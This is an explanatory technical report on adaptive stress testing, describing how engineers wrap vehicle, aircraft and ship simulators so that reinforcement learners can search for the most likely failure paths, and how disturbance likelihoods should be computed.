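# Wrapping simulators so that reinforcement learners can search for failures

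## What is being searched, and what counts as finding something?

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding the most likely way an autonomous system can fail. Engineers run the system, such as the software that steers a car or tells a pilot to climb, in a computer simulation. The wind, the sensor noise and the behavior of other people in such a simulation are usually set at random. In AST, a learning algorithm sets them instead, and over many runs it searches for plausible choices that lead to an accident. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) presented the method at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was then developing. Other researchers have since applied AST to cars and ships.

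### The parts of a simulation

The *system under test* is the controller, planner or model whose failures the engineers want to find. The *environment* is its surroundings, such as the road, the weather, other vehicles and people. A *simulator* is a program that contains both and advances them in discrete steps. At each step, the system under test receives an observation of the environment and responds with an action. The environment then changes, depending on the action and on a *disturbance*. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) use "disturbance" for any random variable that can influence the environment. A gust of wind and a pedestrian's next movement are both disturbances.

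A *path* is one simulated run, from the initial state to the end of the episode. The *event* is the set of simulator states that the search is meant to reach, and a path has found something if it ends in one of them. Users can define any event they like, but in practice it is nearly always a failure. For aircraft, it is usually a near mid-air collision, in which two planes come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. An episode that produces no event stops at the *horizon*, its maximum length.

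A requirement such as "the car shall not hit a pedestrian" concerns both the car and the pedestrian, so nobody can check it by examining the car alone. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give this as one reason why testing has to cover the combined system. They also distinguish safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). A single run can refute a safety property, but no finite run can refute an open-ended promise that the car will eventually arrive, which is why the events searched for in this kind of work are bad things that happen at a definite moment.

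The search algorithm controls the simulator through a *wrapper*, a layer of code that lets it reset the simulation, advance it and read what happened without touching the simulator's internals.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

A small example has all of these parts. A car approaches a crossing while a pedestrian walks across. At each step the pedestrian takes one of three actions, and each action adds to a running total that represents how dangerous the situation has become.

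| Disturbance | Probability | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps pace | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hesitates | 0.09 | 2 |
| Darts | 0.01 | 3 |

The total starts at 0, and a collision occurs as soon as it reaches 6 or more. The probabilities are the same at every step, whatever the pedestrian did before. The car's controller is the system under test, and the numbers in the last column account for its reactions. In one path, the pedestrian keeps pace, hesitates, keeps pace, darts and hesitates again. The total runs 0, 2, 2, 5, 7, so a collision occurs at the fifth step.

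Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) ran a fuller version of this scene in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*. A car starts 35 metres from a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second, and a pedestrian starts 2 metres away at walking speed. A disturbance is a vector of numbers that sets both the pedestrian's motion and the noise in the car's sensors.

### The adversary as a learner

The standard model for making choices in sequence is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number that the decision-maker (the *agent*) receives at each step. Its defining assumption, the Markov property, is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along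 a path.

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that use trial and error to look for the policy with the highest expected return. Many of them estimate, for each state and action, the future return if the agent takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. In the crossing example, a dart's expected return is far higher at a total of 4, where it ends the path in a collision, than at 0. The methods only need to sample transitions between states, which a simulator lets them do without a formula for those transitions.

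In AST, the learner is an adversary. Its actions are the disturbances, and it earns reward for reaching the event by likely steps. The system under test may be a neural network that was trained earlier, but it stays fixed during the search. This can confuse readers who know reinforcement learning as a way to train controllers. The word "environment" can also confuse them, because in reinforcement learning it means everything outside the learner, which here includes the system under test.

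In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues describe inserting a decision point between each pair of time steps. The learner's decisions at these points determine the entire run, replacing the simulator's random draws of the next state. The probabilities are still used, but to score a run rather than to generate it. The learner can make the pedestrian dart at every step, but each dart multiplies the likelihood of the path by 0.01.

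Learning is useful because there are too many sequences to try them all. Three options at each of fifty steps give about 7 × 10²³ sequences. A post by the Stanford AI Lab explains that the Markov property lets the search choose each disturbance from the current state alone, without treating every complete sequence as a separate candidate. In the crossing example, the running total and the number of steps left are all the search needs to know about the past. Realistic simulators have continuous states with many variables, so the learner has to generalise from the paths it has tried.

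### The problem in one line

Write $s_t$ for the simulator's state at step $t$, $x_t$ for the disturbance applied there, and $E$ for the set of event states. The *transition likelihood* $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability, or for continuous quantities the probability density, of that disturbance in that state. AST then looks for the disturbance sequence that solves

$$\max_{x_0,\, x_1,\, \dots} \; \prod_{t=0}^{t_{\text{end}}-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{t_{\text{end}}} \in E.$$

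The solution is the *most likely failure path*. The product is the likelihood of the whole sequence because Lee and colleagues assume that each disturbance depends only on the current state. The end time $t_{\text{end}}$ is not fixed in advance, so a path may reach the event at any step up to the horizon.

The constraint ranks even a very improbable collision above every uneventful run, so likelihood only ranks collisions against one another. The "most likely" failure can therefore still be extremely rare. Without the constraint, the answer for the crossing would be a pedestrian who keeps a steady pace at every step, which is the most likely path of all but of no interest.

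The product also starts from a given initial state, so it measures how likely the failure is once that situation has arisen. The runs in the 2015 aircraft study began in encounters meant to be both realistic and prone to end in a near mid-air collision, so a failure that is fairly likely there may be very unlikely on an average flight.

The formulation is still in use. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) state the same maximisation for a ship whose software must avoid collisions with several other vessels, all of which the learner controls.

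### Why likelihood matters

In many settings an adversary with enough freedom can always force some failure. If an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment, no human or automated driver can avoid the crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) similarly argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car surrounded by traffic cannot guarantee that its neighbours will not hit it. In aviation, Lee and colleagues report a consensus that the likelihood of near mid-air collisions cannot fall to zero, because surveillance is noisy, pilots respond late, and a system that raised an alarm at every possible threat would be unacceptable.

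An engineer learns very little from knowing only that a failure exists. The search needs to prefer a pedestrian who hesitates at a bad moment to one who runs at the car, and it uses the disturbance model to do this. The preference is only as sound as that model, and Koren and colleagues say that AST requires accurate models of all the actors in a scene.

They give two reasons for wanting to find the most likely failure. It exposes a way of failing that engineers can then fix, and its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. The bound applies to each failure path individually. A million failure paths with a probability of one in a billion each would add up to one chance in a thousand, and you couldn't infer that total from the probability of the most likely path.

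### Falsification, probability estimation and proof

*Falsification* is the search for any failure at all. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives a clear example, in which a simulated car with an automatic transmission must stay at or below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. The search chooses throttle and brake settings to try to lower a number called robustness, which here is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. A negative value means a violation. Full throttle at the start and none later gives a peak speed of 119.6 and a robustness of about 0.4, a near miss. Full throttle throughout gives a peak of 120.2 and a robustness of about −0.2, a violation. The procedure does not take into account how often a driver would press the pedal that way.

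This is how falsification differs from AST. Lee and colleagues note that existing falsification algorithms look for the most severe failure, the one with the lowest robustness, while AST looks for the most probable. At the crossing, a falsifier could stop at either two darts in a row or three hesitations. Usage varies, though, and Sitorus and colleagues class AST as a falsification method with an added likelihood objective.

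*Failure-probability estimation* measures how often the system fails across all paths. At the crossing, this is the total probability of every sequence that ends in a collision before the horizon. The obvious method is to run random simulations and count the failures, but this is slow when failures are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if a car has an accident with some small probability $p$ per hour, then $1/p$ hours of testing will show no accident with probability at least $e^{-2}$, about 14%. A million accident-free hours would therefore be weak evidence that the accident rate is below one per million hours. Importance sampling speeds up the estimate by sampling from a distorted distribution in which failures are common, then correcting for the distortion.

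Estimating a system's failure risk and searching for its failures serve different purposes. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the estimated risk of a near mid-air collision with ACAS X was 0.28% of the risk without any such system, compared with 0.8% for its predecessor. Those figures matter for certification but do not explain how the remaining collisions happen. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that the search methods AST and falsification, in turn, tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

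*Formal verification* tries to prove that a system has no failures, using a method that covers every possible run of a mathematical model of the system. A search such as AST covers only the runs it has tried. If AST finds no failures, more searching increases confidence in the system but doesn't prove that none exist.

ACAS X has been studied with both formal proof and AST. *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, a 2026 paper on reusing proofs, restates the safety theorem from the proof work: if the aircraft start in the region where an advisory is safe, and the constants meet some simple conditions, the modelled aircraft never collide. The collision risk in real airspace can still be above zero, because such a theorem rests on assumptions about matters such as the pilot's reaction time. These assumptions can be strong. Earlier proofs required the intruding aircraft to fly in a straight line, a restriction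 that *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removed. The 2015 AST study, by contrast, ran the FAA's own prototype binary rather than a simplified model of its logic.

The standard objection to formal verification, that it doesn't scale, has weakened somewhat for ordinary software. In October 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem had the model Claude prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof, and the programs were single-threaded, in a modelled Linux environment. A street with pedestrians is much harder to describe as a list of assumptions, and for a whole vehicle in traffic, that difficulty may now be a bigger obstacle than the labour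 of proving.

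## Which functions must a simulator expose?

The AST papers name three functions that the wrapper must provide: Initialize, Step and IsTerminal. The list is short because some simulators can expose little more. Lee and colleagues received the aircraft collision avoidance software as a compiled binary that kept variables in memory between calls, where the search could not access them. They point out that even in an open simulator, the state is usually spread across many components, and collecting it in one place can break the software's modularity.

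### Initialize

Initialize puts the simulator into its starting state and returns nothing. In Lee and colleagues' version, its only input is the simulator, and the starting state is always the same. Initialize must restore everything the last run changed, including the memory of components that are easy to overlook. For example, the car in the crosswalk simulator smooths its sensor readings with a filter. If the filter kept its estimate from the previous run, the same disturbances could cause a collision in one run and a near miss in the next.

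*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), the first car study, also used a fixed start. It covered three crosswalk arrangements (a pedestrian 2 metres back, a pedestrian 4 metres back, and two pedestrians on opposite sides), and each needed its own search.

Training a separate learner for each starting state can require a lot of computation. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, wanted to cover every start in which the car is 26.25 to 43.75 metres from the crosswalk and moving at 8.34 to 13.96 metres per second, with ranges also set for the pedestrian's speed and two position coordinates. A grid with ten values for each of these five variables has 100,000 cells, and each cell would need its own learner. They therefore gave Initialize a second input, the starting state. Each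 training run begins at a random point in the ranges, and the learner receives that point as part of its input, so one learner can serve every start in the ranges. Koren and colleagues kept this version in their 2020 statement of the method.

The Initialize function can also run part of the simulation. In the 2026 ship study by Sitorus and colleagues, it picks one of 100 traffic situations at random and lets the ships sail for 250 simulated seconds before the learner makes its first choice.

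### Step

Step advances the simulation under one disturbance and reports the result. In Lee and colleagues' version the input is a *seed*, an integer or vector of integers that fixes the output of the simulator's pseudorandom number generator. The function sets the generator to that seed and draws a disturbance from the disturbance model. It then works out three values, moves the simulator to its next state and returns the values:

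- the transition likelihood of the disturbance
- the event indicator, a true-or-false flag for whether a failure has occurred
- the *miss distance*, a number saying how close a run without a failure came to one

In the car studies, the input is the disturbance itself, together with a definition of the event. The Step function returns the likelihood and whether the event occurred, but not the miss distance. The reward still depends on the distance between the pedestrian and the car when a run ends without the event, so the wrapper has to pass that distance to the search some other way.

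A single call can run a long series of computations. For each pedestrian in the crosswalk simulator of Koren and colleagues, the disturbance has six numbers: two components of acceleration and four errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. Step first moves the pedestrians. The sensor model then measures their new positions and velocities and adds the errors, the filter smooths the result, the driving software chooses an acceleration, and the simulator moves the car. An engineer can replace any of these modules, including the driving software, without changing the search.

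The published versions also differ in which state the event indicator describes. Koren and colleagues test the state after the step, while Lee and colleagues test the state before it. In the five-step path from the crossing example, the last step takes the running total from 5 to 7, past the collision threshold of 6. Koren and colleagues' Step reports the collision on the fifth call. Lee and colleagues' Step tests the total of 5 on that call and returns "false", and only a sixth call would test the total of 7. Their search algorithm allows for this by calling IsTerminal just before each Step. A tester who used their Step but followed the more familiar habit of checking for the end afterwards would end the run with the flag still at "false" and fail to record the collision.

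Step takes most of the computing time. Koren and colleagues found that the simulator's update function was the bottleneck, and they measured the computation in a search by counting calls to that function. Their tree search used 2,000 iterations with a horizon of 100 steps, which allows up to 200,000 calls. If a detailed simulator needed one second per call, the search could take more than two days.

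### IsTerminal

IsTerminal returns "true" if the event has occurred or the run has reached the horizon. It changes nothing in the simulator. If the simulator doesn't count steps, the wrapper must count them so that IsTerminal can tell when the run has reached the horizon.

Many simulations have other natural endings. In the ship study, a run also ends if the ship under test reaches its destination or if two of the other ships hit each other. The testers learn nothing about the collision avoidance software from either outcome. The study's IsTerminal function therefore returns two flags, one for whether the run has ended and one for whether it ended in an event the testers were looking for.

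### A wrapper for the crossing

The wrapper for the crossing example is short enough to show in full. This version accepts the disturbance directly and checks the state after the move.

```
PROBABILITY = { keeps pace: 0.90, hesitates: 0.09, darts: 0.01 }
DANGER      = { keeps pace: 0,    hesitates: 2,    darts: 3    }
HORIZON     = 50

Initialize(start = 0):
    total = start
    steps = 0

Step(disturbance):
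    likelihood    = PROBABILITY[disturbance]
    total         = total + DANGER[disturbance]
    steps         = steps + 1
    event         = (total >= 6)
    miss_distance = max(0, 6 - total)
    return likelihood, event, miss_distance

IsTerminal():
    return (total >= 6) or (steps >= HORIZON)
```

On the five-step path, the calls return the following values.

| Call | Disturbance | Likelihood | Event | Miss distance |
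|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps pace | 0.90 | false | 6 |
| 2 | Hesitates | 0.09 | false | 4 |
| 3 | Keeps pace | 0.90 | false | 4 |
| 4 | Darts | 0.01 | false | 1 |
| 5 | Hesitates | 0.09 | true | 0 |

The search does not receive the running total, but it can multiply the likelihoods to get about 0.000066 for the whole path. It can also use the miss distance to detect that the dart brought the collision much closer.

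To drive the same simulator by seeds, only the top of Step has to change:

```
Step(seed):
    set the random number generator to seed
    disturbance = random draw using PROBABILITY
    ... continue as before
```

In a wrapper around real software, the line that updates the total becomes a series of calls into the simulator. The other lines stay much the same, and the tester has to write most of them.

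### The functions in published software

The Python package for AST is the AST Toolbox, whose tutorial describes version 2020.09.01.0. The user must write a class with three functions. `simulate` takes a list of disturbances and a starting state, runs the whole simulation, and returns the step at which the failure occurred, or −1 if the run reached the horizon first. `is_goal` is the event indicator. `get_reward_info` returns whatever the reward calculation needs, such as the positions of the car and the pedestrians. The package has its own `step` and `is_terminal`, and the tutorial advises against changing them. A separate reward class can calculate how likely each disturbance was, so the simulator doesn't have to return a likelihood.

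Three settings describe the simulator to the package:

- `open_loop` is true if the search must supply all the disturbances before the run starts, and false if it can supply them one at a time. A simulator that reads its whole scenario from a file is open-loop.
- `blackbox_sim_state` is true if the learner can't see the simulator's state and has to rely on the starting conditions and its own past choices.
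- `fixed_init_state` is true if every run starts from the same state.

The settings are not independent, because a learner that reads the state at each step needs a closed-loop simulator. "Open-loop" describes only the search's access to the simulator. The car in an open-loop simulation still brakes for pedestrians, but the search can't change its plans in response. According to the tutorial, open-loop simulators are likely to be far more common than closed-loop ones.

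A search can proceed in steps even when the system under test needs its whole input at once. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that takes a complete flight plan and returns a complete predicted path. They treated each waypoint as one step of the search, collected the waypoints and ran the software once at the end. With 12 waypoints per plan and 5,000 plans, this took 5,000 executions instead of the 60,000 needed to run the software after every waypoint.

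Moss and colleagues released their code as POMDPStressTesting.jl, a package for the Julia language that divides the interface in two. According to the *Guide* from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), the user writes both halves. The "GrayBox" half covers the surroundings: `environment` returns the probability distributions of all the disturbances, and `transition!` applies one step and returns its log-probability. The "BlackBox" half covers the system under test, with `initialize!`, `evaluate!`, `distance`, `isevent` and `isterminal`. Of these, `evaluate!` does the job of Step. SISL's *Library/Interface* explains that the learner chooses disturbance values if the user writes a version of `evaluate!` that accepts them, and chooses seeds otherwise.

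NASA's package, AdaStress.jl, is also written in Julia but uses "black-box" and "gray-box" differently. In AdaStress, a black-box simulation does not expose its random variables and accepts only a seed, while a gray-box simulation lets the search sample the variables and return the values. The rest of this report uses NASA's definitions. The Python toolbox uses "black-box" in yet another sense, since `blackbox_sim_state` concerns only whether the learner can read the state, not how the learner controls the disturbances.

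Most recent work builds on Gymnasium, a general Python interface for reinforcement learning and the successor to the "gym" library. The older toolbox also supports gym through a class called `ASTEnv`, which turns the user's simulator into a gym environment, according to AST Toolbox's *Usage*. A Gymnasium environment has a `reset()` function that returns the first observation and a `step()` function that returns five things: an observation, a reward, a flag for whether the run terminated, a flag for whether a time limit truncated it, and a dictionary for anything else. Sitorus and colleagues list `isTerminal()` among Gymnasium's main calls, but it is their addition, since the standard interface has no function of that name.

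| Task | Python toolbox | POMDPStressTesting.jl | AdaStress.jl | Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a run | `reset` | `initialize!` | `reset!` | `reset()` |
| Advance | `simulate` or `closed_loop_step` | `evaluate!` | `step!` | `step()` |
| Likelihood | Reward class computes it | `transition!` | `step!` returns it | No place of its own |
| Event indicator | `is_goal` | `isevent` | `isevent` | No place of its own |
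| Miss distance | `get_reward_info` | `distance` | `distance` | No place of its own |
| End of run | `is_terminal` | `isterminal` | `isterminal` | Two flags from `step()` |

Gymnasium expects the wrapper to combine likelihood, event and miss distance into a single reward. So a tester who wants to know afterwards which runs failed, and how likely they were, should also put the three values in the dictionary.

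Small differences between packages can cause silent errors. In the paper by Moss and colleagues, the evaluation function returns the probability, event and miss distance, in that order, but in the package's documentation it returns the log-probability, miss distance and event. It can also be unclear whether the function should return a probability or its logarithm. In NASA's *fmdtools-AdaStress integration*, which connects AdaStress to a simulated water pump, the line that returns the logarithm of a probability density has the comment "needs to be a log pdf?"

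### Optional capabilities

A wrapper with the three basic functions is enough for some kinds of search. Others need more access.

| Capability | What the simulator must allow | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing disturbances | Step accepts values, such as an acceleration | Learners that exploit the similarity between similar disturbances |
| Setting the seed | One seed controls all the randomness | Search and replay without access to the disturbances |
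| Choosing the start | Initialize accepts a state | One learner for a whole range of situations |
| Reading observations | The wrapper returns some of the state after each step | A learner that reacts to the system under test |
| Measuring miss distance | The wrapper can compute how near the run came to failure | Progress before the search has found any failure |
| Saving and restoring state | The wrapper can copy the full state and put it back | New runs that start from a promising moment |

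Choosing disturbances gives the learner much more information than setting seeds, because a seed's value doesn't indicate its effect. Seed 41 may make the pedestrian keep pace and seed 42 may make her dart. A tree search can still use seeds, because it only has to record which ones led to good results. A neural network learns best when a small change in its output has a small effect, which is true of accelerations but not of seeds. In the first car study, the tree search therefore supplied seeds, and the neural network supplied the mean and spread of a distribution over disturbances.

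Setting the seed is usually the easiest capability to provide. Lee and colleagues say that it takes only access to the simulator's global seed, though this assumes that every random process draws on the same generator. A simulator written in two languages may well have two generators. NASA's pump model runs in Python while AdaStress runs in Julia, so the wrapper draws a random integer on the Julia side and passes it to Python as the seed for that step. Without this link, the search would be setting a seed that had no effect on the pump. (NASA warns that the notebook may not run correctly, so it is better to read it as an illustration than to copy it.)

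The learner's observations can be partial. In the ship study, the learner receives the ships' positions and speeds and the throttle and rudder commands of the ship under test, but much of the simulator's internal state is hidden from it. According to the tutorial for the Python toolbox, access to the state can make a search faster and more efficient. However, Koren and Kochenderfer found that exposing the state of a large simulator can take considerable work, and they redesigned their learner to do without it.

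Saving and restoring state is the most demanding capability. The Python toolbox needs it for Go-Explore, which returns to promising states and explores onwards from there, and for the Backward Algorithm, which starts near the end of a known path and works back towards its beginning. The user writes `clone_state`, which packs the state into a list of numbers, and `restore_state`, which unpacks it. For the simple crosswalk with one pedestrian, the list has 28 entries. Besides positions and speeds, it holds the car's current estimate of where the pedestrian is, the last disturbance, and the wrapper's own step count. If any of these were missing, the restored run could diverge from the original. A wrapper can also restore a state by rerunning the simulation from the start, but going back to step 90 then takes 90 calls to Step.

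Simulators made of separately built parts make this harder. In *co-simulation*, each part (an engine, a rudder, an autopilot) is a separate model, and a coordinating program passes values between them. The usual standard is the *Functional Mock-up Interface* (FMI), which packages each model as a file called a Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU). The supplier can compile the code inside, so users can run the model without seeing how it works. In a review of optimisation and stress testing with co-simulation, Sadjina, Kyllingstad and Skjong say such black-box parts are a challenge for traditional methods.

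FMI defines functions for saving and restoring a model's state, but support for them is optional. In version 3.0 they are `fmi3GetFMUState` and `fmi3SetFMUState`, and version 2.0 has equivalents. The flag `canGetAndSetFMUState` in each FMU's description file shows whether the FMU supports them, and its default is "false". The ship under test in the 2026 study consists of about ten FMUs, including separate ones for wind, current, rudder and machinery. To restore such a ship exactly, a wrapper would need support from every FMU whose state changes during a run, and it would also have to restore the values in transit between the models. Testers should therefore check the flag in every FMU before planning a search that depends on saved states.

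### Decision steps and integration steps

The word "step" has two meanings in this work. A simulator moves forward in small *integration steps*, which have to be short for the physics to come out right. The search makes its choices at *decision steps*, which can be much longer. In the simulator of an autonomous ferry that Hjelmeland and colleagues stress-tested, an integration step lasts 0.1 seconds and a decision step lasts 1 second, so each choice covers ten integration steps. Step then needs a loop inside it:

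```
Step(disturbance):
    likelihood = probability of disturbance
    event = false
    repeat 10 times:
        advance the simulator by 0.1 s under disturbance
        if a failure has occurred:
            event = true
            leave the loop
    return likelihood, event, miss distance
```

The failure check belongs inside the loop. A typical car moving at 11.2 metres per second travels more than twice its own length in one second, so if the wrapper checked for a collision only once per decision, the car could pass through the pedestrian between checks. The likelihood belongs outside the loop because the search has made only one choice.

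The length of a decision step affects what the search can find. Short steps let the learner change its actions very often. Sitorus and colleagues argue that this produced jerky, unrealistic paths in earlier ship studies, including the ferry study, where the learner set the other vessel's accelerations at fixed intervals. Long steps give smoother paths and fewer choices to search through, but they rule out brief disturbances. If the learner sets a constant sensor error for each one-second step, the search can't produce a glitch lasting a tenth of a second, even if such glitches are the system's main weakness.

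Decision steps need not have a fixed length. In the ship study, the learner steers each of the other two ships by placing waypoints, and chooses again only when one of these ships comes within 300 metres of its current waypoint. The wrapper runs the co-simulation until that happens or the run ends, so the simulated time per decision can vary widely. Each ship can receive at most five waypoints, which limits a run to ten decisions. In the evaluation on the 100 training situations, runs that ended in a collision with the ship under test averaged 5.6 decisions.

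The learner's output always contains waypoints for both ships, although usually only one ship needs a new one. The wrapper ignores the unneeded waypoint, and it adds a 1 or 0 for each ship to the learner's observation to show which waypoints will be used.

Co-simulation adds a third interval, the time between *communication points*, the only times the separate models exchange values. A disturbance in one model cannot reach another until the next communication point, however small each model's integration steps are. When a study states its horizon as a number of steps, readers need to know which kind of step is meant. A horizon of 50 steps covers 5 seconds of ferry traffic if they are integration steps and 50 seconds if they are decision steps.

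### Who supplies what

Only the people who built the simulator can make sure that it resets completely, accepts disturbances or seeds from outside, and always produces the same run from the same inputs. Koren and Kochenderfer require the system under test to be deterministic too, because their learner uses the history of its own choices in place of the state. A tester can check for determinism by running one sequence twice and comparing the results, but usually can't fix nondeterminism from outside.

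The tester defines failure, the miss distance and the horizon, and also supplies the disturbance model unless the simulator already includes one. In the flight-plan study, the system under test was a trajectory predictor from a commercial product still in development, and the researchers built everything else. They used the predictor's output files to detect failures and calculate the miss distance. A domain expert set the typical direction and spacing of the waypoints, and the wind figures came from weather observations.

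According to Moss and colleagues, the system under test can stay entirely closed, since its output is enough to tell whether it failed, but its surroundings may have to be open because the wrapper must return the probability of each disturbance. The wrapper's functions can be written in Julia, C++, Python or MATLAB, or can run a program from the command line. A company can therefore have its controller tested without revealing the source code, provided that someone can supply a simulator with known probabilities for the wind, the sensors and the traffic.

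## What does the probability of a simulated step measure?

The probabilities that a wrapper returns come from a *disturbance model*, which supplies the $p(x \mid s)$ in the formula for the most likely failure path.

### Where the disturbance model comes from

Lee and colleagues name two sources for a disturbance model, expert knowledge and data. For encounters between two aircraft, they used the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model, a statistical model learned from many radar records covering the whole US airspace. It supplies the starting positions and speeds, and then the pilots' commands: changes in airspeed, climb rate and turn rate. For encounters among three aircraft, they set up the start themselves, placing the aircraft on a circle, all heading for its centre, and drawing speeds and altitudes uniformly from ranges they chose.

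Even a model built on radar data covers only part of what can vary. The pilots' commands were the only random element in these experiments. The sensors had no noise, and every pilot obeyed the collision avoidance system perfectly, five seconds after its first instruction and three seconds after any later one. The probability that a pilot ignores an instruction is therefore zero in this model, and the search can't find the failures that would result.

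In the first car study, Koren and colleagues set the pedestrian model by hand. They used a normal distribution centred on zero, so the average pedestrian keeps her speed and direction, and the average sensor error is zero. The spread is 0.01 for sideways acceleration, 0.1 for acceleration along her path and 0.1 for sensor noise. The researchers chose the acceleration values so that pedestrians would cross the street with some sideways movement. They acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behaviour could depend on where she is, where the car is and whether she is paying attention.

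The width of this distribution is unclear. The paper describes the three numbers as diagonal elements of the covariance matrix, which would make them variances, but it writes them with the symbol σ, which normally means a standard deviation. If 0.1 is a standard deviation, a forward acceleration of 0.3 m/s² is three standard deviations from the mean, and its probability density is about 1% of the density at zero acceleration. If 0.1 is a variance, the same acceleration is less than one standard deviation from the mean, and its density is about 64% of the density at zero.

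### Independence from one step to the next

Multiplying one factor per step is correct only if each disturbance, given the current state, is independent of the earlier ones. But many real disturbances persist. A gust lasts several seconds, a misaligned sensor is off in the same direction all day, and a pedestrian reading her phone will probably hesitate more than once.

If hesitations at the crossing are independent, three in a row have a probability of 0.09³, or 0.000729. If a pedestrian who has just hesitated hesitates again with probability 0.5, the probability is 0.09 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225, about 31 times as high. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that under random sampling, a model that neglects even a small correlation between steps can make a real failure mode impossible to discover.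 A reinforcement learner picks the disturbances itself, so it can still produce the three hesitations, but if the model neglects the correlation, the learner will rank that sequence far too low.

The usual fix is to add the missing memory to the state. If $s$ records what the pedestrian did last, $p(x \mid s)$ can give a higher probability to a repeated hesitation, and the product is correct again. For gusts, the state can include the current wind speed, and the disturbance becomes the change in that speed. The wrapper then has to track these variables and use them when it calculates the likelihood.

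Independence also ties the disturbance model to the length of the decision step. If the crossing uses one-second steps, a one-second hesitation contributes a factor of 0.09. If a tester halves the step and keeps the same table, that hesitation takes two steps and contributes 0.09², or 0.0081. The pedestrian's behavior hasn't changed, so a tester who changes the step length also has to refit the model.

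### The starting state

Lipkis and Agogino write the likelihood of a complete run as

$$p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t),$$

where $p(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state and $T$ is the number of steps. They then drop $p(s_0)$, because a factor that every path from a fixed start shares can't affect the ranking.

The probability of the starting state matters when testers compare failures from different searches. Suppose one search starts from a common state and finds a failure path that has a probability of 0.0001 given that state. Another search starts from a state 1,000 times rarer and finds a path that has a probability of 0.01 given that state. The second path looks 100 times as likely as the first, but it is only a tenth as likely once the probabilities of the starting states are included.

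In one of the aircraft failures found by Lee and colleagues, the two aircraft start out heading away from each other but turning towards each other, and they come too close 40 seconds later. The researchers say it is unclear how the aircraft could have got into those positions, or whether they could. The reported density, 4.3·10⁻¹¹, covers only what the pilots did afterwards and leaves out the probability of the starting positions. In the 2026 ship study, each of the 100 traffic situations is equally likely to be the start, which reflects how the testers sampled them, not how often ships meet that way.

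### Probability and density

When the disturbances come from a short list, as at the crossing, $p$ is a probability and can't exceed 1. For a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as an acceleration, the probability of any exact value is zero, so $p$ is a density. Multiplying the density by the width of a narrow interval gives the probability of a value in that interval. A density therefore has units (for an acceleration, "per m/s²") and can exceed 1.

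For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the natural logarithm of the density is

$$\log p(x) = -\log\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right) - \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Searches use logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the densities. The squared term has the same value in any units, but the term that contains only $\sigma$ does not. If a pedestrian's acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², the density at the mean is 3.99 and its logarithm is 1.38. In centimetres, the standard deviation is 10 cm/s², the density is 0.0399, and its logarithm is −3.22. The change of units lowers every step's score by 4.61 without changing the pedestrian's behaviour.

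Two paths with the same number of steps lose the same amount, so their order stays the same. But AST compares paths that reach the failure at different times. Suppose one collision takes 10 steps with an acceleration of 0.2 m/s² at each, and another takes 30 steps with 0.1 m/s² at each.

| Score for the whole path | 10 steps at 0.2 m/s² | 30 steps at 0.1 m/s² | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log density in m/s² | −6.2 | +26.5 | Long path |
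| Log density in cm/s² | −52.2 | −111.6 | Short path |
| Log density relative to the peak | −20 | −15 | Long path |

So the choice of units alone can determine which collision the search reports as most likely. In metres, each uneventful step adds 1.38 to the score, so a learner can score higher by delaying the collision until just before the horizon. In centimetres, each step subtracts at least 3.22, so the learner scores higher by causing a violent collision early.

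The most likely value of a continuous disturbance can have almost any log density. This is easy to overlook because the method is usually explained in terms of probabilities. Sitorus and colleagues, for instance, write that a highly likely disturbance has a log-likelihood near 0, which is true of a probability close to 1 but not necessarily of a density.

### Measuring from the peak

The last row of the table shows a simple remedy. At each step, the wrapper subtracts the log density of the most likely disturbance. That disturbance then scores 0, every other disturbance scores less than 0, and the units cancel.

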